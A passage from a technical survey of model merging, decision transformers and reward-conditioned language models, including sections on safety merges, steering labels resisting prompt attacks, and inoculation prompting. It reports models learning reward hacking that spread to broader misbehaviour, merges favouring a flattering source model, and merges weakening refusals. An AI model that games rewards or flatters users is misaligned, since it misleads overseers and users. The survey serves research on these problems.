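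Akiba, Shing and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes*, evolved the settings instead. Each source model had two, its λ and the share of its changes to keep. With three source models, the search covered only six numbers, which suits CMA-ES, the optimiser ESSA also uses. The search tried 1,000 mixtures and kept the one that solved the most training problems.

Evolutionary search was used to merge a Japanese model with two English mathematics models, each with seven billion parameters, into a model that could do mathematics in Japanese. An answer counted as correct only if the number was right and the working was in Japanese. On 250 test problems, the source models scored 9.6%, 18.4% and 30.0%, and the evolved model scored 52.0%. The same merging technique with standard settings scored 35.2%, so the evolutionary search added about 17 points. Fine-tuning the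 source models on the same training problems reached 43.2% at best.

A merge can change a model's weights only in directions that earlier training found useful for something. This rules out the random drift seen with ES, but it also limits the merge to what its source models have learned.

Bayesian optimisation, which uses past results to choose the next trial, may be a more efficient way to find the settings than evolution. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that it finds competitive mixtures with far fewer evaluations when only the mixing numbers vary. *EvoGM* (2026) describes an approach between the two, in which small neural networks learn from better and worse past mixtures to propose new ones.

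### Merging for safety

Some researchers have merged models to change their behaviour without using an evolutionary search. Fine-tuning a model on a harmless task can make it less safe, and *SafeMERGE* (2025) counters this by merging only selected layers of the fine-tuned model with those of a safety-trained one. For a Llama 2 model fine-tuned on GSM8K, this cut harmful replies from 27.8% to 7.5% on one test and from 16.4% to 5.7% on another, while mathematical accuracy stayed close to the highest among the methods compared.

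Merging can also weaken safety. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-tuned models with their own base models. As the base model's share grew, safety scores on a test of toxic text fell towards the base model's level, while scores for hazardous knowledge hardly changed. The paper argues that this adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the base model. That is reasonable for openly released models, but it does not help a company that merges models for its own product and expects the result to keep refusing harmful requests.

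A developer could have Akiba's search maximise a behavioural score, such as a reward model's rating of the replies. The search adjusts only six numbers, so it has little room to find subtle ways to exploit the score. But if one of the source models flatters users and the reward model overrates flattery, the search can raise the score by giving the flattering model a larger share of the merge.

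## How decision transformers work and where they fail

Evolution searches for one model or prompt that scores well, whereas a decision transformer learns from recordings of both good and bad behaviour, and its user chooses a target score when the model acts. Researchers developed it for video games and simulated robots, and they mostly use it for offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from a fixed set of recordings without trying new actions.

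### Rewards as instructions

Many reinforcement learning methods predict how much reward will follow each action and choose the action with the highest prediction. Schmidhuber (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning Upside Down*, proposed making the reward an input instead. The network receives a command such as "get so much reward within so much time" and outputs an action. Any recorded run contains examples of obeyed commands, because we can pretend that someone asked for whatever happened. A run of 1,000 steps gives about half a million training examples, one for each pair of start and end times.

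*Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a tiny game. One opening move earns 2 points but leads to a position where the only move loses 1. The other earns 1 point and ends the game. A player told to get 1 point in one step should therefore choose the move that ends the game, and a player told to get 1 point in two steps should choose the other.

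Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, turned the idea into a sequence-prediction problem for the kind of network used in language models. They write each recording, or trajectory, as

R̂₁, s₁, a₁, R̂₂, s₂, a₂, …

where sₜ is the state at step t (what the player sees), aₜ is the action, and R̂ₜ is the return-to-go, the sum of all rewards from step t to the end:

R̂ₜ = rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T

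If a game of four steps gives rewards of 0, 2, 0 and 3, the returns-to-go are 5, 5, 3 and 3. Training is ordinary supervised learning. The network reads the sequence up to each state, predicts the action that came next, and adjusts its weights to reduce the error, without favouring actions that led to high returns.

To use the model, an operator sets R̂₁ to the return they want. After each action, the program subtracts the reward received from this target, so a target of 5 becomes 3 after a reward of 2. If an early action earns 4 instead, the model spends the rest of the game predicting actions that go with a return of only 1. A negative reward raises the target, sometimes above any achievable return, and Srivastava's team had to cap the target in a lunar-landing game for this reason.

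With unlimited data and a large enough network, Bayes' rule gives the policy that this training produces:

p(a | s, R) = p₀(a | s) × P(R | s, a) / P(R | s)

Here p₀ is the behaviour that produced the recordings. The model weights each action's probability under p₀ by how often the requested return followed that action. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the same formula with a list of returns, so an operator could set separate targets for several objectives.

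### Results against reinforcement learning and selective imitation

Chen's team trained the decision transformer on 500,000 steps from each of four Atari games, 1% of the available recordings. They compared it with CQL, a leading offline reinforcement learning method that deliberately underestimates the value of unfamiliar actions. They also compared it with plain imitation of all the recordings and of the best 10%. A score of 100 matches a professional player.

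| Game | Decision transformer | CQL | Imitating everything | Imitating the best 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 211.1 | 138.9 | 28.5 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 104.2 | 17.3 | 6.6 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 111.9 | 85.2 | 2.5 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |

The method did best where rewards came late. In one task, the player had to pick up a key in the first room to be rewarded at a door in the third. After training on 1,000 random walks, the decision transformer succeeded 71.8% of the time, compared with 13.1% for CQL. Value-based methods such as CQL pass information about reward backwards one step at a time, which works poorly over long gaps. The return-to-go instead carries the final result directly to the first step.

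But imitating only the successful walks reached 69.9%. On eight robot-control datasets, the decision transformer and imitation of the best 10% of the recordings scored within two points of each other on average. So when good recordings are plentiful, most of the benefit seems to come from selecting them. On Atari, where data was scarce, the decision transformer also benefited from the poor recordings. It also produces a range of policies in one model, which selective imitation cannot do.

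The decision transformer's early lead over offline reinforcement learning did not last. On nine simulated-robot datasets compiled in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* (Yang and Zhang, 2026), it averages 76.2, where 100 is expert performance, and IQL, a later value-based method, averages 76.5. In two medium-sized mazes, IQL scores about 70 and the decision transformer less than 5. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) also found value-based methods better on most datasets. The decision transformer did better on a pen-handling task with only 25 human demonstrations, but value-based methods recovered on a version with 5,000 expert demonstrations.

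### Lucky recordings

Suppose a player can take a sure 5 points or a gamble that pays 10 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. If a decision transformer is trained on recordings of players who chose each option equally often, every recording with a return of 10 comes from someone who gambled. When asked for a return of 10, the model will therefore always gamble, losing 8 points on average. It has correctly learned that players who got 10 had gambled, but using that to choose an action is a mistake because most gambles lose.

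Here the operator could ask for 5 instead, but a better target does not always exist. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) tests a game that offers a sure reward of 1 and two gambles that lose on average. One of the gambles also pays 1 half the time. When asked for 1, the model takes that gamble a third of the time, so it averages −0.17.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a case in which no target works. Suppose a good action earns 1 point 90% of the time, a bad one earns 1 point 10% of the time, and both otherwise earn nothing. If the recorded players chose the good action only 10% of the time, both actions produce successes equally often in the data (0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1). A model asked for 1 point therefore picks each action half the time and averages 0.5, while always choosing the good action would average 0.9. More data would not help, because the error comes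 from the formula.

Paster's team prove that a model can reliably achieve a goal only if we learn nothing about the environment's random outcomes from knowing that a recording reached that goal. A high return fails this test because it suggests the player was lucky, but an average return can pass. Schmidhuber had already suggested using expected rewards as commands when outcomes are random.

Their fix, ESPER, has three stages. It first trains a network to sort the recordings into groups that help predict the player's actions but not how the environment responds. It then replaces each recording's return with an average for its group. Finally, it trains a decision transformer on the new labels. In the example with the sure 5 points, the gamblers would form a group labelled −8 and the cautious players a group labelled 5. Asking for 5 would then give the cautious action, and no recording would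 be labelled 10.

ESPER reached the maximum score of 1.0 in the gambling game. In a version of the sliding puzzle 2048, where the score is the share of games won, it scored 0.81, compared with 0.70 for CQL and 0.57 for the decision transformer. The decision transformer did no better with five million recorded steps than with 5% of them. In Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left a column undefended, ESPER scored 0.99 and CQL 0.61. The paper gives conflicting figures for the decision transformer in this game, 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text, but both are well below ESPER's score.

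The repair depends on a network that can predict the environment reasonably well, and the sorting stage is sensitive to its settings. The problem did not show up in the standard tests because Atari games and simulated robots respond to the same action in almost the same way each time.

### Returns missing from the data

If every recording earned between 0 and 5 points, a request for 8 has no defined answer, because P(R | s, a) and P(R | s) are both zero and the formula divides zero by zero. The network still outputs an action, but the data does not determine which one. Such requests sometimes work. On Seaquest, Chen and colleagues obtained a higher return than any in the recordings by requesting one. An operator cannot know in advance whether this will happen.

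A return can also be possible but too rare to appear in the training data. One example is a game, adapted from one by Brandfonbrener and colleagues, that ends at the first mistake or after 20 moves. Behind door A, each correct move earns 1 point, and the recorded players moved correctly 10% of the time. Behind door B, each correct move earns half a point, and they moved correctly 50% of the time. A player who always moves correctly does better behind door A, earning 20 points instead of 10.

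A request for 5 points nevertheless leads to door B, because the probability of five correct moves in a row behind door A is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000, while the probability of ten behind door B is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000. The only useful requests that favour door A are for more than 10 points. If the players chose the doors equally often, about one recording in 200 billion would contain a score that high. A request for 0 would also favour door A, because most players there failed at once. A value-based method needs far less data, because it can learn the value of each move separately and add them up.

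Brandfonbrener's team saw the same effect in a simple simulation. A point moving across a plane earned positive reward in a central goal region and negative reward in a ring around it. The recorded random walks that reached the goal had usually spent longer in the ring than in the goal, so few or none had a positive total. Models trained to condition on returns never learned to earn a positive total. When the reward rose gradually towards the goal, these models performed well, though not as well as IQL.

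The same researchers prove a bound that combines luck and coverage. For unlimited data and rewards between 0 and 1 per step,

return requested − average return obtained ≤ ε(1/α + 2)H²

where ε is the largest chance that a step has an unexpected result, α is the smallest chance, over the possible starting states, that a recording has the requested return, and H is the number of steps. If nothing is random after the start, ε is zero and the average return is at least what the operator requested. The guarantee weakens quickly as the task gets longer or the requested return gets rarer.

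### Joining halves of different trajectories

Suppose some recorded travellers start in town A. Half of them go to town B, where they always take the wrong road and score 0. Other travellers start in town C, pass through B, take the right road and score 1. The best plan from A is to go to B and then take the right road. The recordings contain both steps, but no traveller from A ever scored 1, so a request for a score of 1 at A is undefined.

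A value-based method solves this easily. It learns that taking the right road from B is worth 1, so being in B is worth 1, and so is going from A to B. Researchers call this stitching. A decision transformer instead labels each action with the reward that followed it in the same recording, and that reward is 0 in every recording that goes from A to B.

Brandfonbrener and colleagues tested whether a neural network could overcome this difficulty by generalising. In the easier of two simulated tasks, one set of recordings led from the start to a region that a second set crossed on the way to the goal. The decision transformer failed completely. It takes the history as well as the current state as input, and every recording from the start continued to the top of the area instead of turning towards the goal. A smaller network from *RvS* (2021), which takes only the current state and the target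 as input, almost matched the value-based methods. It did so by copying the most common action until it reached the second set of recordings. This approach failed on the harder task, where most of the recordings from the start led in another direction.

Stitching helps explain the maze results, because the recorded routes wander and a good route has to combine pieces of several. However, Chen and colleagues found shortest paths through a small graph with a model trained only on random walks. They had the model generate a new highest plausible return at every node. This can work when some walks from each node reach the goal. In the example of the towns, the model would still have no basis for going from A to B.

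### Asking for one return and getting another

A decision transformer may miss the requested return even when the data contains that return and luck plays no part. Chen and colleagues reported a strong correlation between requested and obtained returns, with an almost perfect match on some tasks. But in *Return-Aligned Decision Transformer*, Tanaka, Abe and colleagues (2024) later found that a decision transformer controlling a four-legged robot earned far more than every target they set. It kept collecting reward at nearly the same rate after the return-to-go had fallen below zero.

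They traced this to the attention mechanism, which determines how much each token contributes to a prediction. The state tokens received most of the weight and the return tokens very little. Srivastava's team had found the same problem in simpler networks, where adding the command to the other inputs gave very inconsistent results. They had to multiply the command into the network's internal signals, which made it harder for the command to have no effect after training.

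Tanaka's version keeps the returns in a separate sequence. In one component, each state and action token attends only to return tokens, so some of the model's attention must go to the returns. Another component rescales and shifts each token's features according to the return-to-go at the same step. Across targets within the range of the training data, these changes reduced the average gap between requested and obtained returns by 44.6% on the robot tasks and 65.5% on Atari. On one dataset for the four-legged robot, the gap fell from 23.2 to 3.5 points, where 100 is the distance between the lowest and highest targets. On another dataset, for a two-legged runner, the gap barely changed.

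Yang and Zhang train a second network, a critic, to estimate how much reward will follow each action. During training, they raise or lower the requested return and compare the critic's estimates for the two resulting actions. If a higher request produces an action that the critic rates lower, or the reverse, they add a penalty equal to the difference. They also add a small convolutional layer, which makes the return tokens easier for the decision transformer to use. The table compares their method, Q-Align DT, with others that use a critic. The target error is the typical gap between the requested and obtained scores.

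| Method | Average score on nine robot datasets | Score in a medium maze | Target error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision transformer | 76.2 | 4.3 | 21.4 |
| QT | 89.8 | 78.6 | 34.2 |
| QCS | 90.3 | 81.6 | 32.8 |
| Q-Align DT | 95.2 | 85.6 | 9.0 |

QT and QCS train the model to choose actions that the critic rates highly. This raises scores but makes the requested return matter less, so both methods follow targets worse than the original decision transformer does. Q-Align DT also scores highly but follows targets much better. Yang and Zhang used it to make a simulated runner match various speeds by changing only the requested return, although they had never trained it on that task. Q-Align DT did far better than the other decision transformers and slightly worse than one of the methods trained specifically for the task.

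In these tests, Tanaka's method had an error of 18.6, only a little better than the original's 21.4. The choice of targets probably explains much of the difference from Tanaka's own results. Yang and Zhang requested scores across the benchmark's whole range, including some that few or no recordings reached, so their error figures reflect both poor control and a lack of data.

Chen and colleagues suggested that decision transformers need no special caution about unfamiliar actions because they never optimise a learned estimate of value, and so cannot exploit its errors. Q-Align DT loses part of that protection by using a critic. Yang and Zhang prove that, under idealised conditions, their model picks the action with the highest estimated value when the requested return is very large.

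### Learning from new attempts

A direct way to fill gaps in the data is to let the model act and train it on the results. Srivastava and colleagues did this from the start with upside-down reinforcement learning. Their program keeps the best trajectories so far and sets target returns between the average return of those trajectories and one standard deviation above it. It labels each new attempt with the return actually earned, adds it to the collection and trains again. Tanaka and colleagues note that Zheng and colleagues applied online fine-tuning to decision transformers in 2022.

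In tests by Srivastava's team, the loop beat two standard reinforcement learning methods in a game of dodging fireballs, matched one and lost to another at lunar landing, and was much slower at balancing a double pendulum. When the researchers withheld all rewards until the end of each episode, it kept much of its performance, while the standard methods failed or became unstable or very slow. Although most of one lunar-landing agent's later training had used high-scoring episodes, it could still produce low scores on request, and the correlation between requested and obtained returns was about 0.98.

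New attempts can produce returns missing from the recorded data and join segments that no recording had combined, but they do not remove the problem of luck. A program that keeps only the best trajectories also keeps the lucky ones. In the gamble that pays 10 one time in ten, its collection would gradually fill with wins and, with the losses discarded, would not show how often the gamble fails.

### A single reply and a long task

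When a language model writes one reply, the tokens are the actions and the text so far is the state. Adding a given token to a given text always produces the same result, so the environment adds no randomness. The prompts vary, but Brandfonbrener's bound allows for random starting states. If the reply receives a single score at the end, the return-to-go is the same at every token, so the method reduces to putting a label in front of the reply, as reward-conditioned language models do.

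Luck can still affect an answer's score, because the score depends on who rates it. Suppose every rater gives a plain answer 4 out of 5, while one rater in ten gives a provocative answer 5 and the others give it 1. If each recorded answer has one rating, a request for 5 produces only provocative answers, which average 1.4. Developers can largely avoid this by labelling each answer with the average of several ratings, which serves the same purpose as ESPER's group averages.

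Missing returns are as much of a problem for text as for games. If a dataset contains excellent answers to easy questions but none to hard ones, the network has to extrapolate to produce an excellent answer to a hard question. The network can also learn to ignore the return label. Stitching matters less for text, because two replies that begin differently never reach exactly the same state again. A value-based method would therefore also have to rely on the network to generalise.

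All four failures apply again to agents that act over many steps. Websites, other programs and people respond unpredictably, and Paster and colleagues list conversation among the tasks that involve chance. Suppose an agent that books travel can check the dates first and always score 9, or skip the check and score 10 in 80% of cases and −20 in the rest. Skipping the check averages only 4, but an agent asked for 10 will skip it every time. ESPER's remedy would require a network that predicts how users and websites respond, which is much harder than predicting an opponent in Connect Four.

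The bound also becomes useless over long tasks. If a task has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of surprise, and the requested return appears in a tenth of the recordings, the bound allows a shortfall of up to 300 points, although the largest possible return is 50. Agents can reach the same web page or the same version of a program by different routes, so their recordings contain useful pieces to stitch together. But a language-model agent usually takes its whole history as input, as the decision transformer did when it failed the easier stitching test.

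## Language models trained to condition on scores and labels

In reward conditioning, the text version of the decision transformer, developers collect replies of mixed quality, score them, turn each score into a label in front of the reply, and train the model to reduce

−Σ log p(yᵢ | label, prompt, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the reply. This is the loss used in supervised fine-tuning (SFT), with one more piece of input. Training on a bad reply does make similar replies more likely, but mainly after a label that marks them as bad. When people use the model, the developer adds the label that goes with the replies they want.

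### Kinds of label

The simplest label is a rank. In *Quark*, Lu, Welleck and colleagues (2022) had OpenAI's GPT-2 continue 85,000 prompts from a collection designed to provoke offensive text. They scored each continuation with an automatic toxicity classifier, sorted the continuations by score into five equal groups, and gave each group its own token. They then trained the model on all five groups, with a KL penalty to keep it close to the original. Next, they used the best group's token to sample more text, added it to the pool of continuations, and repeated the sorting and training. As the pool improved, a continuation had to be less toxic to receive the best group's token.

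In *Aligning Language Models with Offline Learning from Human Feedback*, Hu, Tao and colleagues (2023) wrote each reply's score into the prompt, a method they call conditional alignment. They subtracted the average score and divided by the standard deviation, so a reply two standard deviations better than average was labelled 2.00. They trained only on replies collected before training.

*SteerLM* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) lets the user set several attributes of a response separately. Its labels rate seven attributes from 0 to 9, so a user can ask for quality 9, toxicity 0 and humour 6.

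1. Train a model to predict a reply's attributes, using conversations that people have rated.
2. Use this model to label further conversations.
3. Train a second model to write replies that match the labels.
4. Ask the second model for replies of quality 9, label them with the attributes that the first model predicts for them, and train on these too.

If a reply in step 4 scores only 6, it becomes an example of quality 6. Upside-down reinforcement learning relabels its failed attempts in the same way.

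Labels can also be ordinary words. In *Chain of Hindsight aligns Language Models with Feedback*, Liu, Sferrazza and Abbeel (2023) put two replies to the same prompt in one sequence, the worse one after "Bad:" and the better one after "Good:". The model therefore has the worse reply in its context while it learns to predict the better one. The two replies are often very similar, so the model could reduce its loss by copying the earlier one. To discourage this, the researchers hid up to 5% of the earlier tokens at random.

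*Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback* (Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues, 2024) introduced ALT, a method that keeps Quark's cycle of sampling and sorting but replaces its special tokens with phrases such as "very toxic" and "nontoxic". These words had already appeared in GPT-2's pretraining data, whereas the model had to learn the meaning of Quark's tokens from scratch.

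### Comparisons with reinforcement learning

Four of the teams compared their method with PPO on the same kind of model.

| Method | Model | Measure | Reward conditioning | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quark | GPT-2 large | Chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic | 3.5% | 4.4% |
| Conditional alignment | 8 billion parameters | GPT-4's rating out of 10 | 7.06 | 7.02 |
| Chain of Hindsight | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Summaries that human raters preferred (24% were ties) | 45.3% | 30.8% |
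| ALT | GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | Summaries that GPT-4 preferred | 50% | 50% |

Reward conditioning did at least as well as PPO in every comparison, but these models are small and old by current standards. People who compared text from Quark and PPO on the main set of prompts judged each method less toxic equally often, and Chain of Hindsight did slightly worse than plain SFT on the smallest models tested. Most of the teams also built their own PPO baselines, and the Countdown experiments with evolution strategies showed how much a weak baseline can distort such a comparison.

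The savings in computation are easier to believe. Conditional alignment took 65 GPU-hours and PPO took 730, mainly because PPO has to generate replies during training and coordinate four networks. Hu and colleagues had not fully optimised their PPO system, so a better one would narrow the gap.

Abadal Lloret and colleagues say that ALT matched PPO on summaries with about 20% of the training samples, but this figure counts only prompts. ALT used 19,000 prompts, compared with PPO's 116,000, and sampled 96 summaries for each prompt, or about 1.8 million in total.

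The ALT paper also reports 62% less toxicity than PPO, but it takes PPO's score from the Quark paper. The developer had since updated the toxicity classifier, and Quark's score fell from 0.196 to 0.148 when the ALT researchers measured the same model again. If PPO's score had fallen in proportion, ALT would be about 50% less toxic than PPO.

There is less evidence about DPO. On dialogue, a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with ALT came close to a DPO model in helpfulness and wrote fewer harmful replies. However, GPT-3.5 supplied both the training labels and the categories used to report the results.

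### What bad replies and new attempts contribute

Plain SFT on mixed data teaches a model to imitate good and bad replies alike, and filtering throws the bad ones away. Labels let the model learn from the bad replies too. Dong and colleagues measured the benefit by training a 43-billion-parameter model on the same conversations with and without labels. GPT-4 rated its answers at 79.7% of ChatGPT's score without labels and 96.2% with them. Human ratings worked less well as labels than the predictions of a model trained on those ratings, probably because the predictor smoothed out disagreements between raters.

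Hu and colleagues tested filtering by training a model only on replies with above-average scores. Its GPT-4 score was 6.05, below the 6.45 of plain SFT and a full point below conditional alignment. Conditioning on labels compared better with filtering here than in robot control, where decision transformers did no better on average than imitation of the best recordings.

Filtering can lead to higher reward, though. When Lu and colleagues trained only on the least toxic fifth of the text, the chance of a toxic continuation fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. But the text became much less fluent, and its variety fell by nearly half. Training on the other four fifths as well seems to have helped the model keep its text fluent and varied while it learned what to avoid.

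Quark's results depended heavily on a reinforcement learning loop of sampling and scoring, although a common argument for reward conditioning is that it needs no such loop. When Quark's developers took all the new samples from the original GPT-2, the chance of a toxic continuation was 18.3%, compared with 3.5% when they sampled from the improved model.

SteerLM, by contrast, gained only half a percentage point from training on its own replies. It had first been trained on hundreds of thousands of conversations, many of them good, whereas GPT-2's good examples had to come from its own output. Developers therefore seem able to skip training a model on its own output only if they already have good data.

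### Whether the model follows the label

The return given to a decision transformer sometimes doesn't affect its actions, and labels for text can also have little effect. Dong and colleagues gave their model 100 conversation openings that had led other models to reply very inappropriately, and varied only the toxicity label. The average toxicity of the replies rose from 0.063 at label 0 to only 0.104 at label 9, on a scale from 0 to 1. The humour label had a more abrupt effect. When asked for a joke, the model told one at humour 9, but at 6 or below it replied that it didn't know any.

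Quark's tokens worked better, with toxicity falling steadily from the worst group's token to the best. Its five groups were equal in size, so the model was trained on plenty of text at every level. SteerLM's training conversations may have contained too few toxic replies for it to learn what a toxicity score of 9 means.

*HelpSteer2* (2024) identifies a more basic weakness, which is that nothing in SteerLM's training checks whether the replies have the attributes requested. Its remedy, SteerLM 2.0, starts from the reply probabilities that a perfect reward-conditioned model would have:

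P(reply | label, prompt) ∝ P(label | prompt, reply) × P(reply | prompt)

The first factor comes from the model that predicts attributes, and the second from an ordinary SFT model. This is the decision transformer's formula, but developers can now calculate both factors for any reply.

Suppose the SFT model and the SteerLM model both write replies A and B equally often, even when the label specifies top helpfulness. The predictor gives A an 80% chance of deserving that label and B a 20% chance, so the target is to write A four times as often as B. SteerLM 2.0 samples ten replies per prompt, compares each reply's target share with its share under the current model, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference. Initially, this makes A more likely and B less likely. The correction gives the label more influence over the replies, but it requires sampling and scoring, which SteerLM had largely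 avoided.

Choosing better words also strengthens the label and takes fewer resources. With the same classifier and the same five groups, ALT's phrases reduced the chance of a toxic continuation to 0.4%, compared with 1.8% for Quark on the updated classifier. GPT-4 rated ALT's summaries above PPO's 50% of the time, and Quark's above PPO's 36% of the time. Liu and colleagues found a smaller benefit when they compared fuller phrases with bare "Good" and "Bad" labels. Raters preferred the phrases 15% of the time and the bare labels 11%, and called the rest ties.

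Longer feedback does not necessarily help. Abadal Lloret and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 write free-form criticism of each summary and used that as the label. After six rounds, the model was no better than before: GPT-4 preferred its summaries to the original model's 51% of the time. GPT-3.5 had sometimes given contradictory criticism of the same summary. It was more consistent when it had to choose from a fixed list, so the problem seems to be the scorer more than written feedback itself.

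### What else the label reveals

Developers calculate a label from the finished reply, so it can reflect anything that affected the score. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a user asks how to manage time better. The model gives sensible advice when the label is 5.00, but produces a request for Python code to solve differential equations when it is −5.00. The lowest scores in the training data presumably went to replies that did not match their prompts, so the model learned that "bad" means off-topic, which does little to help it avoid plausible but wrong answers.

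Quality labels can also reflect length. SteerLM's answers averaged 1,906 characters and ChatGPT's 1,193, and both people and GPT-4 may rate longer answers more highly. Asking for quality 9 may therefore also mean asking for a longer answer. In *HelpSteer2*, people rate verbosity separately from helpfulness, so a developer can ask for the maximum of 4 on helpfulness but only 2 on verbosity.

A label can even reflect the prompt instead of the reply. Suppose the replies to an easy question score between 7 and 9, and those to a hard question between 2 and 4. If developers rank all the replies together, the easy question gets only good labels and the hard one only bad labels, so the model cannot learn from the labels which reply to a given question is better. Abadal Lloret and colleagues ran into this problem when they applied Quark to summaries, and found it crucial to rank the replies to each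 prompt separately.

Reward models trained on comparisons make this problem worse, because a response that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than a response that scores 2 on another. Training the scorer on absolute ratings, as *HelpSteer2* does, avoids this.

Whatever form the label takes, the model learns what the scorer rates as good. The people who ranked answers from conditional alignment looked for rich content, clarity and a friendly tone, but did not check whether the answers were true, so their ranking cannot show whether a high label makes a model more honest. Hu and colleagues requested a score of 5.00, although most of their training replies scored between −2.5 and 2.5. This worked well in their tests, but the model had few examples of such high-scoring replies to learn from, and some of those may not have deserved their scores.

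### Unwanted behaviour on request

A model that learns from labelled bad replies can still write bad replies. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that users can ask SteerLM for toxic or violent text, and consider this ability useful for game characters and for testing safeguards. They suggest letting most users control only some attributes. Lu and colleagues propose deleting the tokens that label the most toxic groups of text before releasing a model. This removes the easiest way to ask for toxic text, but the rest of the network keeps what it learned from those examples, and a user might find another way to make it produce such text.

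Training a model on bad replies it did not produce may carry a further risk. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used GRPO to train 11 models on simulated users, some of whom rewarded harmful advice. They found that a model has some protection when it learns only from its own replies, because it can reinforce only behaviour it already produces. Training on replies from other sources bypassed that protection. They did not test reward conditioning, but SteerLM and conditional alignment both learn mostly from replies the model did not produce, so they would have to rely on the labels to contain the bad behaviour.

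### Labels during pretraining

All of these methods add labels after the model has learned from unlabelled text. In 2023, Tomasz Korbak and colleagues instead labelled segments of the pretraining text, marking each as good or bad with a special token. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Steerable by Design* that this reduced undesirable text, including under adversarial prompts, without harming performance on other tasks. *Safety Pretraining*, by Pratyush Maini and colleagues (2025), combined harmfulness tags with filtering, rewritten text and examples of refusals, which makes it harder to tell how much the tags contribute.

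Castillo and colleagues explain why early labels might be harder to override. Suppose pretraining text comes from an encyclopedia and a rude internet forum, and 20% of forum sentences contain an insult. An ordinary model has to infer the source from the text so far. If that text makes the forum seem 50% likely, the chance of an insult in the next sentence is 10%. A user can raise that chance by writing more like the forum. A model that receives the source as a label doesn't have to infer it, so the user's text has less influence.

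Their three-billion-parameter model, Mancelle-3B, uses 844 labels instead of two. They created the labels by running a small Google model on short segments of text and recording which of its internal features were active. They discarded the features that were hard to interpret and grouped similar ones. A label can mark a feature as present or absent in the coming segment, or leave it unspecified. The labels describe content without judging it, so an operator still has to decide which ones to set.

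A separate network, called an encoder, processes the labels. The part of the model that writes text receives the encoder's output but cannot change it. The team also spliced together pieces of different documents, which made the preceding text less useful for predicting what came next and the labels more useful. When nobody sets a label, the model predicts labels for the next segment itself.

Castillo and colleagues tested the design by steering models towards a concept and then letting an attacker add text to the user's prompt to remove that concept from the replies. One attacker used GEPA, the prompt-evolution method, and another was a language model trained with GRPO. For comparison, they trained Pythia, an older open model of similar size, to follow either a written instruction or SteerLM-style labels in its prompt.

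| Model and method of steering | Steering left after the GEPA attack | Concepts removed by the GRPO attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Mancelle, labels derived from examples | 92% | 2 of 37 |
| Mancelle, labels derived from a one-sentence description | 88% | 1 of 33 |
| Pythia, trained to follow an instruction | 85% | 21 of 47 |
| Pythia, trained to follow SteerLM-style labels | 73% | 11 of 33 |

The team also tried several ways of steering two stronger models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and SmolLM3-3B. With prompt steering, only 26% and 19% of the steering, respectively, survived the GEPA attack. The most convincing comparison is between two smaller models of about 400 million parameters, trained on the same data with the same recipe. After the attacks on the prompt, the model with the separate label channel still scored between 1.25 and 1.50 out of 2 for expressing the concept, while the ordinary model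 scored at most 0.83.

This robustness did not extend to attackers who could write directly into the network's internal signals. They weakened Mancelle's steering about as much as they weakened other methods. The model also scored lower than its rivals on the general-knowledge test MMLU, with 35.0% compared with 38.6% for the retrained Pythia and 57.0% for Qwen. Castillo and colleagues attribute this to its small pretraining set, which they repeated nearly ten times. Labelling enough text to avoid the repetition would take about half as much computation as the pretraining itself. A strong label channel protects a company's choices from its users, but it offers no protection once someone else can set the labels, because whoever sets them can steer the model.

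### Inoculation prompting

Developers can also use conditioning to reduce an unwanted trait. In inoculation prompting, they ask for the trait in the training prompts and leave the request out when people use the model. Suppose a training set contains clear medical explanations, but every reply flatters the user. Ordinary SFT would teach the model both the medicine and the flattery. If every training prompt includes the instruction "Flatter the user", the model should still learn the medicine but flatter less when the instruction is absent.

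The SFT loss suggests why this might work. If the model chooses between flattering and not flattering, each flattering example raises the log-odds of flattery in proportion to 1 − p, where p is its current probability. Without the instruction, p might be 0.1, which makes this factor 0.9. With the instruction, p might be 0.95, which makes it 0.05, or 18 times smaller. The instruction does not make the medical content much more predictable, so the model learns that content almost as fast as it would without the instruction.

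By the same arithmetic, the instruction must produce the trait before training starts. Developers also have to know which fault to name, but they do not need to score each reply or find clean examples to contrast with the bad ones.

Inoculation prompting has also had some success in reinforcement learning. In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic studied models that learned to hack rewards in the company's training environments. According to a summary by Eshuijs and colleagues, the hacking led to broader misbehaviour, both on safety tests and in realistic tasks where the model acted as an agent. Inoculation prompting and more varied safety training were among the remedies that worked.

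The calculation for SFT does not apply directly to reinforcement learning, which rewards the hack whether or not the prompt asks for it. A plausible explanation is that a model told to exploit the scorer is following instructions when it does so, so learning the exploit is less likely to make it generally disobedient or deceptive. Eshuijs and colleagues caution that the study is hard to reproduce because it used closed models and reported few training details.

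Inoculation, like labelling, leaves the model able to produce the unwanted behaviour when prompted for it. A user who writes something close to the training instruction may bring the behaviour back, so developers would need to test the model with and without such prompts.

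## Methods of imitation learning for language models

Imitation learning needs only demonstrations, written by people or by a stronger model, whereas reward conditioning needs a score or label for every reply. Language models usually learn from these demonstrations by supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Robotics researchers found weaknesses in this kind of copying long ago, and several of their remedies now work on text.

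### Copying one token at a time

SFT uses the same loss as reward conditioning, but without the label and with a demonstration as the reply:

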